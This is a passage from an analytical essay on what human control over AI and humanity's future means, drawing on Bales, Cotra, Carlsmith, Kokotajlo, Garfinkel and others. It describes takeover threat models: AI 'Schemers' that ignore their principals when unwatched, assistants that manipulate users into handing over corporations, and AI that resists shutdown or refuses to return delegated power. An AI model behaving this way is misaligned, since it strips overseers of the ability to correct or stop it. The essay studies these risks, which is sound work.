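- how precisely, easily and often one can intervene;
- whether one can change or stop it.

Control can be direct, as when a driver turns the steering wheel, or indirect, as when a passenger gives directions to a chauffeur. It can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver stays in control in bad weather or when tired, while a beginner may manage only in good conditions. Different aspects of control can also belong to different people. If programmers understood an AI model, its users monitored it, and a regulator had the authority to stop it, each would have only a little control.

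The first aspect on the list can exist without the others. A benevolent guardian might act on people's values even if they could not understand, monitor or stop it. Judged by this aspect alone, people would seem to have considerable control, but they would depend entirely on the guardian staying benevolent.

### When control is bad

Nyholm is mainly interested in whether control is good. Writers on AI usually value it for keeping people safe, but more direct control can make people less safe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it may stop at once and cause a crash.

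Control can also be good or bad in itself, and Nyholm argues that this depends on who controls whom or what. Many philosophers admire self-control for its own sake. Control over another adult, with slavery as the extreme case, is usually wrong in itself. Some AI systems may be extensions of their users' agency, in which case controlling them would be a form of self-control. But if an AI system were a person, it might be wrong to control it and dangerous to lose control of it. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons with full moral status, but still finds it ethically problematic to want complete control over a robot that closely resembles a human, because of what this would symbolise.

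The paper's argument about humanoid robots is weaker than its general point, since a symbolic wrong seems minor beside a serious risk to people's safety. The general point also applies to relations among humans. We can't tell whether it is good for humans to have control without knowing what they control, and whether that includes other people.

### Whether anyone can control a society

Some theorists deny that anyone can control a society. Chin and colleagues respond to a version of this objection from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who build on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. On this view, social systems continually reproduce themselves through their own internal processes. Outsiders can disturb such a system but can't dictate how it reacts, because those processes determine its reaction. Politics is more like a turbulent ecology than a machine, and the belief that anyone controls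 it is a fantasy. If this is right, humanity cannot lose control of its future, because it has never had it.

Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways its own logic can accommodate, by shaping conditions rather than issuing commands. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. The delivery company shapes conditions when it offers its drivers a bonus, and it gets its parcels delivered. They see the disagreement as largely one of framing, because Watson and Brezovec emphasise how little outsiders can achieve while they emphasise what outsiders can still do. They add that if we gave up the word "control", we could not distinguish a government that can steer towards its goals from one that cannot.

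The reply refutes the claim that control has to mean command, but it does not show that anyone can reliably steer a whole society, which is a question of fact. Shaping conditions counts as control only if the desired results follow often enough, and this is easier to show for a company's deliveries this week than for a civilisation over a century. The objection remains useful only as a warning against assuming that people have control just because they hold the offices that are supposed to provide it.

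### Three kinds of disempowerment

Many warnings about AI takeover assume that if AI systems gained enormous power, people would lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) argues that one defense of this assumption, that more power for one party means less for another, confuses two kinds of power. Power *over* people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power *to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and one party can gain it without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do more things, but the patients gain too.

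The usual argument that AI will seek power is about power to. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all want them. It takes further argument to show that people would lose anything as a result. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss:

| Kind of disempowerment | What it involves | What would make it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI has illegitimate power over people | AI benefits from human labour or fears human resistance, and force works better than trade |
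| Incapacitation | People can no longer build flourishing lives of their own | AI has goals so broad that it takes the resources people need, or severely restricts what they do |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation | AI has goals on the scale of civilisation, and enough power to pursue them |

Power over others is not always domination. A good basketball coach tells players how to train and where to play, but with their consent and for their benefit. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems in question do not care about human flourishing, which would make their power over people harder to defend.

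AI systems would have a reason to actively dominate people only if their capabilities fell within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". They would need to be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that human labour was useless to them and human resistance harmless. This zone may not exist, since any AI able to control humanity might already have little to gain from doing so. Even within the zone, AI systems might gain more from trade than from force. Nations often trade for goods they could try to seize, because wars are destructive and the aggressor may lose. People could also retaliate against an AI system with the help of other AI systems.

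Incapacitation does not depend on the Goldilocks zone, because an AI system could deprive people of resources even if it had no use for people and no fear of them. Whether it would do so depends more on how broad its goals are. A system that aims only to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, by any means and for as long as possible, always has a use for more resources. If it were powerful enough, it might take the land, energy and materials that people need to live. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals of this kind.

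Disenfranchisement can happen even if people live well. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and maintains a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a far larger civilisation. People still control their own lives and planet, but they have almost no say in what happens everywhere else. Bales does not settle whether to call this disempowerment. That depends partly on whether anything is bad about it, which may depend on whether the AI civilisation is a good one.

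Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI. The case for expecting them is fairly strong if AI systems become radically more capable than humans, have very broad goals and pursue power without limit. Bales considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. AI has become much more capable since the paper appeared in April 2024, which makes the first assumption more plausible. But more capable systems would not necessarily have broad goals, or gain more by force than by cooperation.

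These conditions also apply mainly to AI systems that actively seize power. The paper sets aside cases that resemble systemic control loss, in which many systems with modest goals together leave humanity without resources or influence. Its conclusion that radical disempowerment requires extremely strong AI therefore may not apply to gradual disempowerment.

### Which humans are in control

It is not obvious that humanity can be in control of anything. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity differs from a company in kind as well as in size. It has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and many institutions, through culture, markets and the spread of ideas. Chin and colleagues still speak of humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

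They defend such talk with the example of mathematics. Nobody officially set the discovery of mathematical truths as the field's goal, but an observer can infer it from what mathematicians do. This method works less well for humanity. If we infer humanity's goals from its behaviour, almost anything it does will look like success, and we would have to conclude, for example, that it wants traffic jams. To recognise a failure, we need evidence of what people want that is independent of what happens, such as votes or surveys. Such evidence will often show that people want incompatible things.

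It is therefore clearer to ask which people and institutions can set goals for the shared future and reach them. The same event can affect their control very differently. Chin and colleagues point out that when the Titanic sank, the captain lost control of the ship and of his own life. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but still achieved their higher goals of staying alive and getting to America.

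The earlier case of a dictator with obedient AI is more extreme. Suppose a small group rules the world this way, with AI systems running the army, the courts and the tax offices. The rulers can set and reset goals, they receive accurate information, their orders take effect, they have ample means to deal with opposition, and the AI systems share their aims. They therefore meet all four requirements for control, and investigators could trace every outcome to a human. By Bales's definition, humanity as a whole has not been disenfranchised, because even a single human dictator's whims count as human influence over civilisation. Bales treats a group that uses AI to seize power as a separate route, which disempowers all other humans. The rulers might also deprive most people of the means to live well, which would be incapacitation without the disenfranchisement of humanity.

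Chin and colleagues explain how a government can gain control at its people's expense. In a democracy, voters limit what the government can do, because it will lose office if it acts against their wishes. The government can also limit what the people can do, for example by restricting free speech, and AI may help it more than it helps everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues describe how rulers depend on people's work, which includes the work of soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Obedient AI systems would remove that dependence. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably would protect people from a misaligned AI, but it would also make rulers more secure in power.

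"Humans are in control" can therefore mean that at least one human controls the future, or that most humans have a share in controlling it. The second implies the first, but the first would be true even if one person controlled the future and everyone else had no say.

Many groups can also lose control at the same time. According to Chin and colleagues, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through direct software connections in 2025. A fault in one company's models could disrupt thousands of businesses at once.

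The distinction also affects how we should compare human rule with AI rule. An AI system that faithfully carried out the results of worldwide votes would give far more people influence over the future than a human dictator would, even if no human made the detailed decisions. Someone who cares only that a human has the final say would have to prefer the dictator.

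## Losing control and no longer deciding

A person can have the final say on something and still not control it. To decide is to make the particular choice oneself. To be in control, as Chin and colleagues define it, is to be able to set goals and reach them reliably. People can do either without the other, so there are four combinations:

| | People control the outcome | People do not control the outcome |
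|---|---|---|
| People decide | A pilot flies an aircraft by hand | Managers approve an advertising campaign without reading it |
| Someone or something else decides | A government leaves interest rates to a central bank, but can change the bank's target or powers | Someone puts their savings into a trust that they can't change or cancel |

One flight could include all four cases. A pilot flying by hand decides every turn and controls where the aircraft goes. With the autopilot on, the pilot no longer makes the small corrections, but has set the course, watches the instruments and can switch the autopilot off. If a fault cut the link between the controls and the wings, the pilot could choose to turn left, but the aircraft would fly straight on. If the autopilot kept flying and the pilot could not switch it off, the pilot would neither decide nor control where the aircraft went.

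Central banks show that people can delegate a very important decision and stay in control. The British government sets an inflation target of 2% a year, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. Ministers gave up choosing the rate so that they could not cut it before an election. But they see the inflation figures every month, they can change the target, and Parliament can amend the law that made the Bank independent. Governments in the euro area have less control, because the European Central Bank's independence is set out in treaties that can be amended only if every EU country agrees.

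Someone who sets up a revocable trust can usually change its terms, replace the trustee or take the money back, while someone who sets up an irrevocable trust generally cannot. The trustees may make identical investments for years in both cases, so an observer who looked only at who was deciding could not tell which person had lost control of the money.

### Approval as a formality

Organisations can easily mistake approval for control. In 2026, Starbucks Korea declared 18 May "Tank Day" to promote its large steel tumblers, which it calls "tanks". That date is the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, a pro-democracy revolt that the military government crushed. The slogan, "Tak on the desk!", recalled a notorious police lie. After a student activist died under torture in 1987, the police blamed his death on the sound of an investigator striking a desk.

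Seven people took part in the campaign's four stages of approval, which ran from the person in charge of the event up to the chief executive. BizHankook's *Approved without even opening the attachment* reports that nobody raised a concern at any stage. According to AFP's *Starbucks Korea reveals series of mishaps leading to 'Tank Day' campaign*, an executive of the parent company, Shinsegae Group, said that some of them signed as a matter of routine, without opening the design file. The company also skipped its usual legal review to save time. Inside Retail's *One week later the Starbucks Korea boycott is still ongoing* (2026) reports that the sales team settled the name and date on 15 April, then added the slogan on 8 May without telling management. Even a careful manager might therefore have missed the slogan, though not the name or the date.

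All seven had a say in the decision, and any of them might have stopped the campaign by objecting. But those who never opened the file could not have known what they were approving, so they lacked the information to judge when to intervene.

The parent company, Shinsegae, had more control than its managers did. *Police raid Starbucks' South Korean HQ over ad campaign that evoked massacre* (Kim, 2026) reports that Shinsegae cancelled the campaign within hours and dismissed the chief executive. But it could not undo the damage. Weekly payments at Starbucks Korea fell by 26.3%, and police searched the company's headquarters in August.

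The case is poor evidence that AI misled anyone. Staff said they had asked an AI system for suggestions, but AFP found it unclear whether they used any, and three of the five people on the team refused to hand over their phones to the company's investigators. Breen (2026), in *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?*, suggests that companies are starting to outsource judgement itself. But the investigation documented people signing things they had not read, a practice much older than AI.

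But AI could make this more common. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that draw up the options and describe the trade-offs between them. If an AI system narrows 400 possible suppliers to three and a manager picks one, the manager makes the final decision, but the system has had most of the influence on which supplier is chosen.

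More approvals would not necessarily help either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests to check an AI system's work may start approving them by habit. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. The paper also warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", which means putting a person with no meaningful control into a process to take the blame when it fails.

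### What keeps delegation under control

Suppose a company lets an AI agent do all its purchasing. The company is still in control if it can get the supplies it wants even when the agent makes mistakes or the company changes its mind. This requires four things:

1. **The company can tell how things are going.** If all its information came from the agent, it would not notice a mistake that the agent missed or concealed.
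2. **It can change the goals.** An agent that went on buying the cheapest paper after the company had asked for recycled paper would be serving a goal the company no longer had.
3. **It can take the power back in practice.** Otherwise the company could notice that the agent was ignoring it and have no remedy.
4. **The agent has not shaped its wishes.** If the agent had persuaded the managers to want whatever it was already buying, the first three conditions could all hold and the managers would never use them.

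None of these requires anyone to approve each purchase. The British government's arrangement with the Bank of England meets them fairly well, although central bankers influence what politicians think about inflation.

The third condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which AI agents failed their users. It distinguishes between limiting beforehand what an agent may do, stopping it while it acts, and reversing the action afterwards. When users did regain control, they generally had to go outside the interface they had used to instruct the agent. In some cases they used a second device or asked an administrator, and in one the police entered an apartment. An undo button works only if the original operation preserved what the reversal needs. Users can recover a deleted file if a backup exists, but they can't take back what a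 recipient has already read in an email.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) describes what people would need to take power back from agents that act inside their online accounts. Users should be able to dismiss the agent without closing the account, and dismissal should cancel the agent's login credentials and stop any actions it has scheduled. If users can't effectively revoke the agent's access, the paper argues, the arrangement begins to resemble a transfer of the account.

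People also need the skill to use a power once they have it back. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft and more than four minutes to use it, but they did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A society that had left its power grid or its courts to AI systems for fifty years might similarly have the legal right to take them back but nobody who could run them.

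### The eight-year-old heir

Cotra's story of the eight-year-old who inherits a company is a good test of these conditions, because the child has formal authority over everything. The child must hire an adult to run the company, invest the money and act as a parent, but has no references to check and no trusted adult to ask. Cotra describes three types of candidate. Saints want to help. Sycophants do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

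The child could ask the candidates to explain their strategies, but would not know which strategies were good. Choosing the candidate whose decisions were most like the child's own would probably ruin the company. The child could also try out several candidates and keep whoever produced the most happiness or money, but Sycophants and Schemers would both do well.

The first condition therefore fails, which undermines the next two. A child who can't tell how the company is doing doesn't know when to change its goals. A Sycophant would readily accept new goals, even disastrous ones, while a Schemer would ignore them whenever the child wasn't watching. The child might have the legal right to dismiss the manager, but would have to choose a replacement using the same unreliable tests. According to Cotra, an heir who realises the mistake in adulthood may well be penniless and "powerless to reverse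 that".

Taken strictly, the fourth condition would rule out good guardians along with bad ones. Any manager, even a Saint, will influence what the heir wants at eighteen by choosing the heir's school and home, as every parent does. The condition should exclude only influence that bypasses the heir's judgement or helps keep the manager in the job. It should allow the manager to teach the heir to read a balance sheet, which also shapes what the heir will want but makes the manager easier to dismiss.

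Even a child who hired a Saint would not be in control. Things would go well, but only by luck, since the child could just as easily have picked a Schemer using the same tests. The child would gain control later if the Saint educated them well and then stepped aside.

Cotra calls the analogy imperfect, and it is too pessimistic in one respect, because the child is alone, while people who employ AI systems have colleagues, auditors and other AI systems. Cotra reports that optimists hope to reward some AI systems for exposing the misconduct of others, which would be like paying one candidate to inspect another's accounts. Pessimists expect most of the systems to be Schemers, which would gain more by cooperating with each other than by helping people. The optimists' plan would restore the first condition only if the inspectors were honest or benefited from being honest.

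### Whether losing most decisions means losing control

The fourth step of the argument from AI Impacts is that if AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future. This is not generally true, because people can delegate decisions without giving up control. AI Impacts begins with the example of cars, which people may soon rarely drive themselves, and suggests that the same could happen wherever people use their judgement. But passengers in a self-driving taxi still choose where to go, can see whether they are getting there, and can use another company next time.

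Spam filters and fraud checks already make more decisions in a day than their owners could make in a lifetime, yet the owners are still in control. This supports AI Impacts' own counterargument about superior software and shows that the number of decisions a system makes is a poor guide to who is in control.

But the example of navigation apps doesn't show that people would stay in control of much more capable AI. People have kept control of these apps because an app does one job, its users notice when they arrive at the wrong place, they can ignore it, and it has little influence on where they want to go. None of these conditions holds because the app is good at finding routes. An AI system that ran a company, checked the accounts and advised the owner on what to aim for might meet none of them.

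AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo on how that might happen. He imagines AI systems that start as personal assistants, give their users biased information and manipulate them emotionally. Users trust them with more and more important tasks, including the design of more advanced AI, until the systems are "effectively in control of large corporations". In this story, people lose control because the AI systems deceive them, and each new task matters mainly because it gives the systems more opportunities to do so.

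The third condition could also fail without any deception, through the competitive pressure behind what Bales calls systemic control loss. Each firm might be able to stop using its AI system tomorrow, but the economy as a whole could not easily go back to working without AI.

The fourth step is more plausible in a weaker form: if AI systems make most of the important decisions, at least one of the four conditions will probably fail. Control requires all four, so someone could be confident about each and still expect people to lose control. Suppose each condition had an 80% chance of holding. If the four were independent, the chance that all would hold is

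0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If the conditions are not independent, the chance that people keep all four could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever failed together, to 80%, if all four always did. The real conditions would probably tend to fail together, because people who cannot tell how things are going also don't know when to step in. That makes people more likely to keep all four than if the conditions were independent, but also more likely to lose several if they lose one.

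Even the weaker form does not specify how long the loss would last. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path to permanent disempowerment, and evidence that people are handing over decisions supports only its first stage. In the later stages, people's meaningful agency erodes and they lose any realistic means of restoring it.

### Voluntary transfers and AI citizens

Some writers, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, define loss of control so that people can only lose it to AI systems that misbehave. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says an AI system has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways such as resisting shutdown, lying about its motives or taking unauthorised resources, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. He says a loss of control has occurred when rogue AI systems, whether or not they work together, end up as the dominant actors on the planet,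 with humans "sidelined, or dead".

Voluntary transfers of power do not count, as long as nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made them. If a dictator gives an AI general command of the army and the general conquers a neighbouring country as the dictator intended, it has not gone rogue. It would go rogue by refusing to return the army when the dictator asked. The definition therefore covers a delegate that prevents people from taking power back, but not cases where people can't take it back because nobody else can command an army.

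Carlsmith draws the line here because discussions of AI alignment have often confused two problems: stopping AI systems from seeking power in ways nobody intended, and making sure that things go well if AI systems have power, however they got it. An engineer might solve the first problem by building systems that never go rogue and still not have solved the second.

Voluntary transfers still matter to the first problem because they make rogue behaviour more effective. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they already did most of the security work, and could coerce people more easily if they ran the police and the army. What people delegate therefore matters as much as how much they delegate. An AI system that runs the police and the courts could resist dismissal far more easily than one that writes all the world's advertisements.

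A reader of an earlier version of the essay raised a difficult case. Suppose people grant AI systems legal rights and the systems become part of society. Humans survive and thrive. Over time, the AI citizens lawfully gain most of the wealth, status and political power, and they mostly have alien goals. Many humans also copy their minds onto computers and stop calling themselves human. The reader asked whether this would be a takeover and whether humans would have been disempowered.

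The reply was that the case needed more detail, but that if AI systems not descended from humans ended up with most of the power, it would be a takeover and humans would have been disempowered. Whether the takeover was bad would depend partly on how much value the future contained. One concession was that the case gave some reason to focus on uncooperative takeovers, which Carlsmith does in the later essay. In a footnote, he gives "law-abiding AI citizens" as an example of AI systems that hold power without being rogue or under human control.

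Both verdicts are reasonable, because the later definition is about how the AI systems got their power and the earlier reply was about who ended up with it. Judged by the four conditions, the humans in this story no longer control the future, since they could take power back only if the AI citizens let them.

It is also unclear whether the transfer was voluntary in the sense that matters. People chose to grant the rights and then made millions of separate sales, appointments and votes, but nobody had to agree to the overall result. A family that sells its farm one field at a time makes only voluntary sales, and may still be dismayed to have no farm left. Carlsmith's definition excludes manipulation and coercion at each step, but it doesn't require that anyone foresaw or wanted the overall result.

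### The point of no return

If people are in control only while they can take decisions back, the important date is when they lose that ability. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) calls this the point of no return. He defines it as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might come years before AI systems have political power.

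He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI system is still securely confined, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and rival developers will soon release their own systems. In the second, fairly weak AI systems are spread throughout the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has divided the public so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

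AI systems do not yet make most of the important decisions in any of these examples. People could therefore lose control of the future while still making nearly all the decisions themselves. Conversely, a government with a central bank can stay in control after it has stopped deciding. The fourth step of AI Impacts' argument allows for neither possibility, because it treats the share of decisions that AI systems make as the sign that people have lost control.

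A critic objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a particular means of intervening, and illustrated this with a net that has to catch a falling ball. A ball of mass m that has fallen for t seconds has momentum mgt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the net can stop a momentum of at most X, the last moment at which it can catch the ball is

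t = X / (mg).

A falling one-kilogram ball reaches the point of no return after five seconds if the net can stop 49 kilogram-metres per second, and after ten seconds if the net is twice as strong. Because this point depends on the net, it would be a mistake to work it out first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to a group and the influence it currently has. The critic still doubted that there would be a single identifiable date, since people may lose influence in many small steps, some of them long ago. Kokotajlo's post allows for a gradual loss, but its title and career planning advice both depend on there being a date. The objection doesn't affect his main point that people who wait for a visible takeover before acting will probably be too late.

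The discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* concerns a "soft" point of no return, where people could still turn AI systems off in theory but governments no longer have the political will. One objection is that political will comes and goes, so governments that lack it today could regain it. This seems right unless something prevents them from regaining it. For example, each year of dependence might make switching off more expensive, or the AI systems might influence public opinion in their own favour. Anyone who claims that humanity has passed a soft point of no return should be able to name such a mechanism.

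### Giving up control willingly

Suppose that after years of debate, humanity votes to give AI systems permanent authority over its future, and nobody deceives or pressures the voters. This is not a loss of control under Carlsmith's definition, but it is under Chin and colleagues' definition, because people could no longer set and reset the goals that determine their future.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "loss", which can mean no longer having something or having someone take it away. A woman who gives her house to her son no longer has it, though nobody took it from her, and she cannot move back in if they quarrel. In the vote, people would likewise use their control to give it up. Calling this a loss of control describes their situation afterwards and leaves open whether they chose well.

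A permanent handover, unlike the gift of a house, binds people who did not agree to it, including voters who opposed it and people born later. It also prevents anyone from correcting mistakes, including mistakes about what the AI systems would do. These are reasons to keep the handover reversible for as long as possible. Carlsmith takes a similar view for the near term. He thinks people should perhaps eventually accept a wholesale "hand-off" of their role as agents, but he would like them first to use AI to become wiser and better informed, and to keep trying to understand the situation themselves.

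But people cannot always insist on being able to take power back. Carlsmith notes that they might transfer power to AI systems because the systems are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and deserve protections, resources and a part in politics. Rights that humans could cancel whenever they liked would offer little protection. If AI systems deserved rights, insisting on the third condition would be unjust, as it would be for a government to insist on being able to re-enslave people it had freed. Whether a handover would be good therefore depends on more than who holds power afterwards. Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, questions more generally whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal.

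Societies would also have to decide who may agree to a permanent handover on everyone else's behalf, and no existing institution has clear authority to give that consent for all of humanity.

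## Whether humanity has ever controlled its future

To lose control of the future, humanity must first have had it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that it ever did, and so finds it unclear what people fear when they talk of losing it. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody chose the largest changes in human history. Over the last ten thousand years, farming displaced hunting and gathering, states grew more complex, slavery became common, disease spread, and hierarchies of class and gender hardened. Nobody really chose the modern industrial world either, or understood it as it arrived.
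2. Such changes come about through competition, in which groups with an advantage displace the others, and through random drift, in which customs change by chance.
3. As long as either force is strong, no generation can choose the future.
4. It is therefore ambiguous what "losing control" of the future would mean.

The first step concerns the overall direction of history. Individuals chose to plant wheat or attack a neighbour, and Garfinkel grants that a few groups, such as the early Christians, had a lasting influence. But nobody who planted wheat was trying to create a society with kings and tax collectors. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the first farmers had some control over their harvests but none over where farming would lead.

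Garfinkel thinks that over long periods drift has mattered less than technology and economics. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. The argument doesn't depend on this guess, because either drift or technological and economic change would be enough to stop a generation from choosing its future.

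### What people could lose instead

Garfinkel suggests three more precise worries about what could happen if people handle AI badly:

- Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating closely and then making some of its choices permanent.

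Garfinkel illustrates the first worry with *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. These people may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. The second worry is not about control, since people without any influence could still be content. He points out that the missed opportunity would be a loss only if the generation that took control chose a better future than the one that would have come about anyway.

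All three could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. Garfinkel compares the missed opportunity to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The plan failed because of politics, and a different bomb design would not have saved it. Someone who had assumed that humanity would control its future once engineers could build obedient AI should therefore expect less from research on building it, and more from work on cooperation between states and companies.

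One of several replies from Garfinkel's readers was that people can lose the potential for something they have never had. A medical student who is forced to drop out loses a career as a surgeon without ever having operated on anyone. In the same way, AI could take away humanity's chance to control its future.

Another reader went further and suggested that AI will take control whatever people do, so shaping this transition is humanity's first and last chance to gain control. This cannot be more probable than the claim that AI offers one chance among several. The reader accepted that, but thought an only chance would matter so much that it might be worth basing most work on AI risk on that possibility. This reasoning assumes that AI will inevitably take control, and the reader gave no argument for that.

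A third reader took "losing control" to mean that AI could lead to futures that people today would endorse far less than the ones humans would otherwise choose. Garfinkel agreed this could happen but said farming had done the same by hunter-gatherers' standards. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by theirs. But how bad the outcome is and how much freedom people have to choose it are separate questions.

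### Assadi's evolutionary future

The reply about lost potential works only if humanity could someday stop competition from determining its future. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Assadi that Garfinkel supervised, examines what this would take. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition leads the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and people can also set up competition on purpose, as they do with elections.

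Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected the change if asked. But a band that refused to farm could not stop farming from spreading, and risked losing its land. Assadi calls this account a plausible interpretation of the evidence, which includes genetic studies of how farmers spread across Europe.

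Competition could shape the future in a similar way. It might settle into a pattern that nobody can leave without falling behind, especially if technology eventually stops advancing. It might also change what the competitors value, so anyone who later gained the power to choose would choose differently.

Three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A single government could ban practices that give an advantage but have results nobody wants.
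- **Strong coordination.** States could achieve the same by agreement.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** Communities could ignore their competitors if nobody could conquer them. Hunter-gatherers on some remote islands had this protection until farming societies built ships that could reach them.

No government has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would also have to last to control the future. Coordination between states is difficult because they cannot easily bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60:40 and avoid the deaths, but the weaker country has no guarantee that the stronger one won't use its gains to demand more.

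Technology might help if rivals jointly built machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the other not to sabotage them. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard that trust may be to establish. Entrants had to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked legitimate but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

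AI might also make choices last. Assadi suggests that a civilisation could give advanced AI systems its goals and have them enforce its laws. The systems would not age or die, and people could reset them if their goals changed. This supports the idea that AI could give humanity control it has never had, though a small group might set the goals.

### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability must be at least the probability that all three fail:

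P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a world government is 0.3. If there is none, the chance of strong coordination is 0.3, and if that fails too, the chance of a strong defensive advantage is 0.2. The lower bound is then

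0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.39.

The true probability could be higher, because even a world government might fail to restrain competition. Assadi adds that the figure should be lower if humanity might first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI. A 10% chance of either happening would lower the bound to 0.39 × 0.9 ≈ 0.35.

Assadi uses the formula to show how confident someone must be to dismiss an evolutionary future, and doesn't defend any particular numbers. A person who gave all three conditions the same chance would have to put each at just over 63% to bring the bound below 5%.

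The calculation's weakest assumption is that competition decides everything unless one of the conditions holds. "Strong" coordination is also a matter of degree. States might cooperate enough to control a few dangerous technologies while competing over everything else, and people would then have chosen part of their future.

### When people have chosen together

People have made some choices of this kind. The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, developed a system in the 1970s to prevent overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

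In a larger example, governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries phased out nearly all CFC production. This shows that rival states can make a deliberate choice about their shared future.

But phasing out CFCs was unusually easy. A few companies made most of them, substitutes became available, and a country that kept using them would have gained little over its rivals. A country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind economically and militarily. The Baruch Plan, which failed, is the closer comparison because it concerned a technology with great military value.

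Countries also keep some costly practices without any treaty. Assadi notes that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and replacing fossil fuels would reduce the costs of pollution. Competition has not yet forced them to stop. Assadi argues that this freedom may not last because it depends on two current conditions. People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, but they would have less to spare if growth ended and populations kept rising. Technology also changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate inefficient institutions before conditions change again.

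Taking control could be dangerous too. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a totalitarian world government could let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no direct evidence of a better way to live. Humanity would have escaped competition, but most people would have no more say in the future than before.

### Why institutions have served people

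Kulveit and colleagues accept that economies, states and cultures have produced much of what people want partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But they put more weight on these systems' dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed. This is a more modest starting point than the claim that humanity steers history.

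| | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend what they earn | AI does the work, so wages no longer give most people money to spend |
| State | People pay taxes, staff the army and police, and apply the law | AI profits fund the state, and AI systems carry out its orders |
| Culture | Ideas need living people to adopt and spread them | AI systems create and spread ideas, including harmful ones |

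In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. People can buy a cup of coffee because they have earned money, and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn it too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work. Falling wages could be a late warning, because in a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

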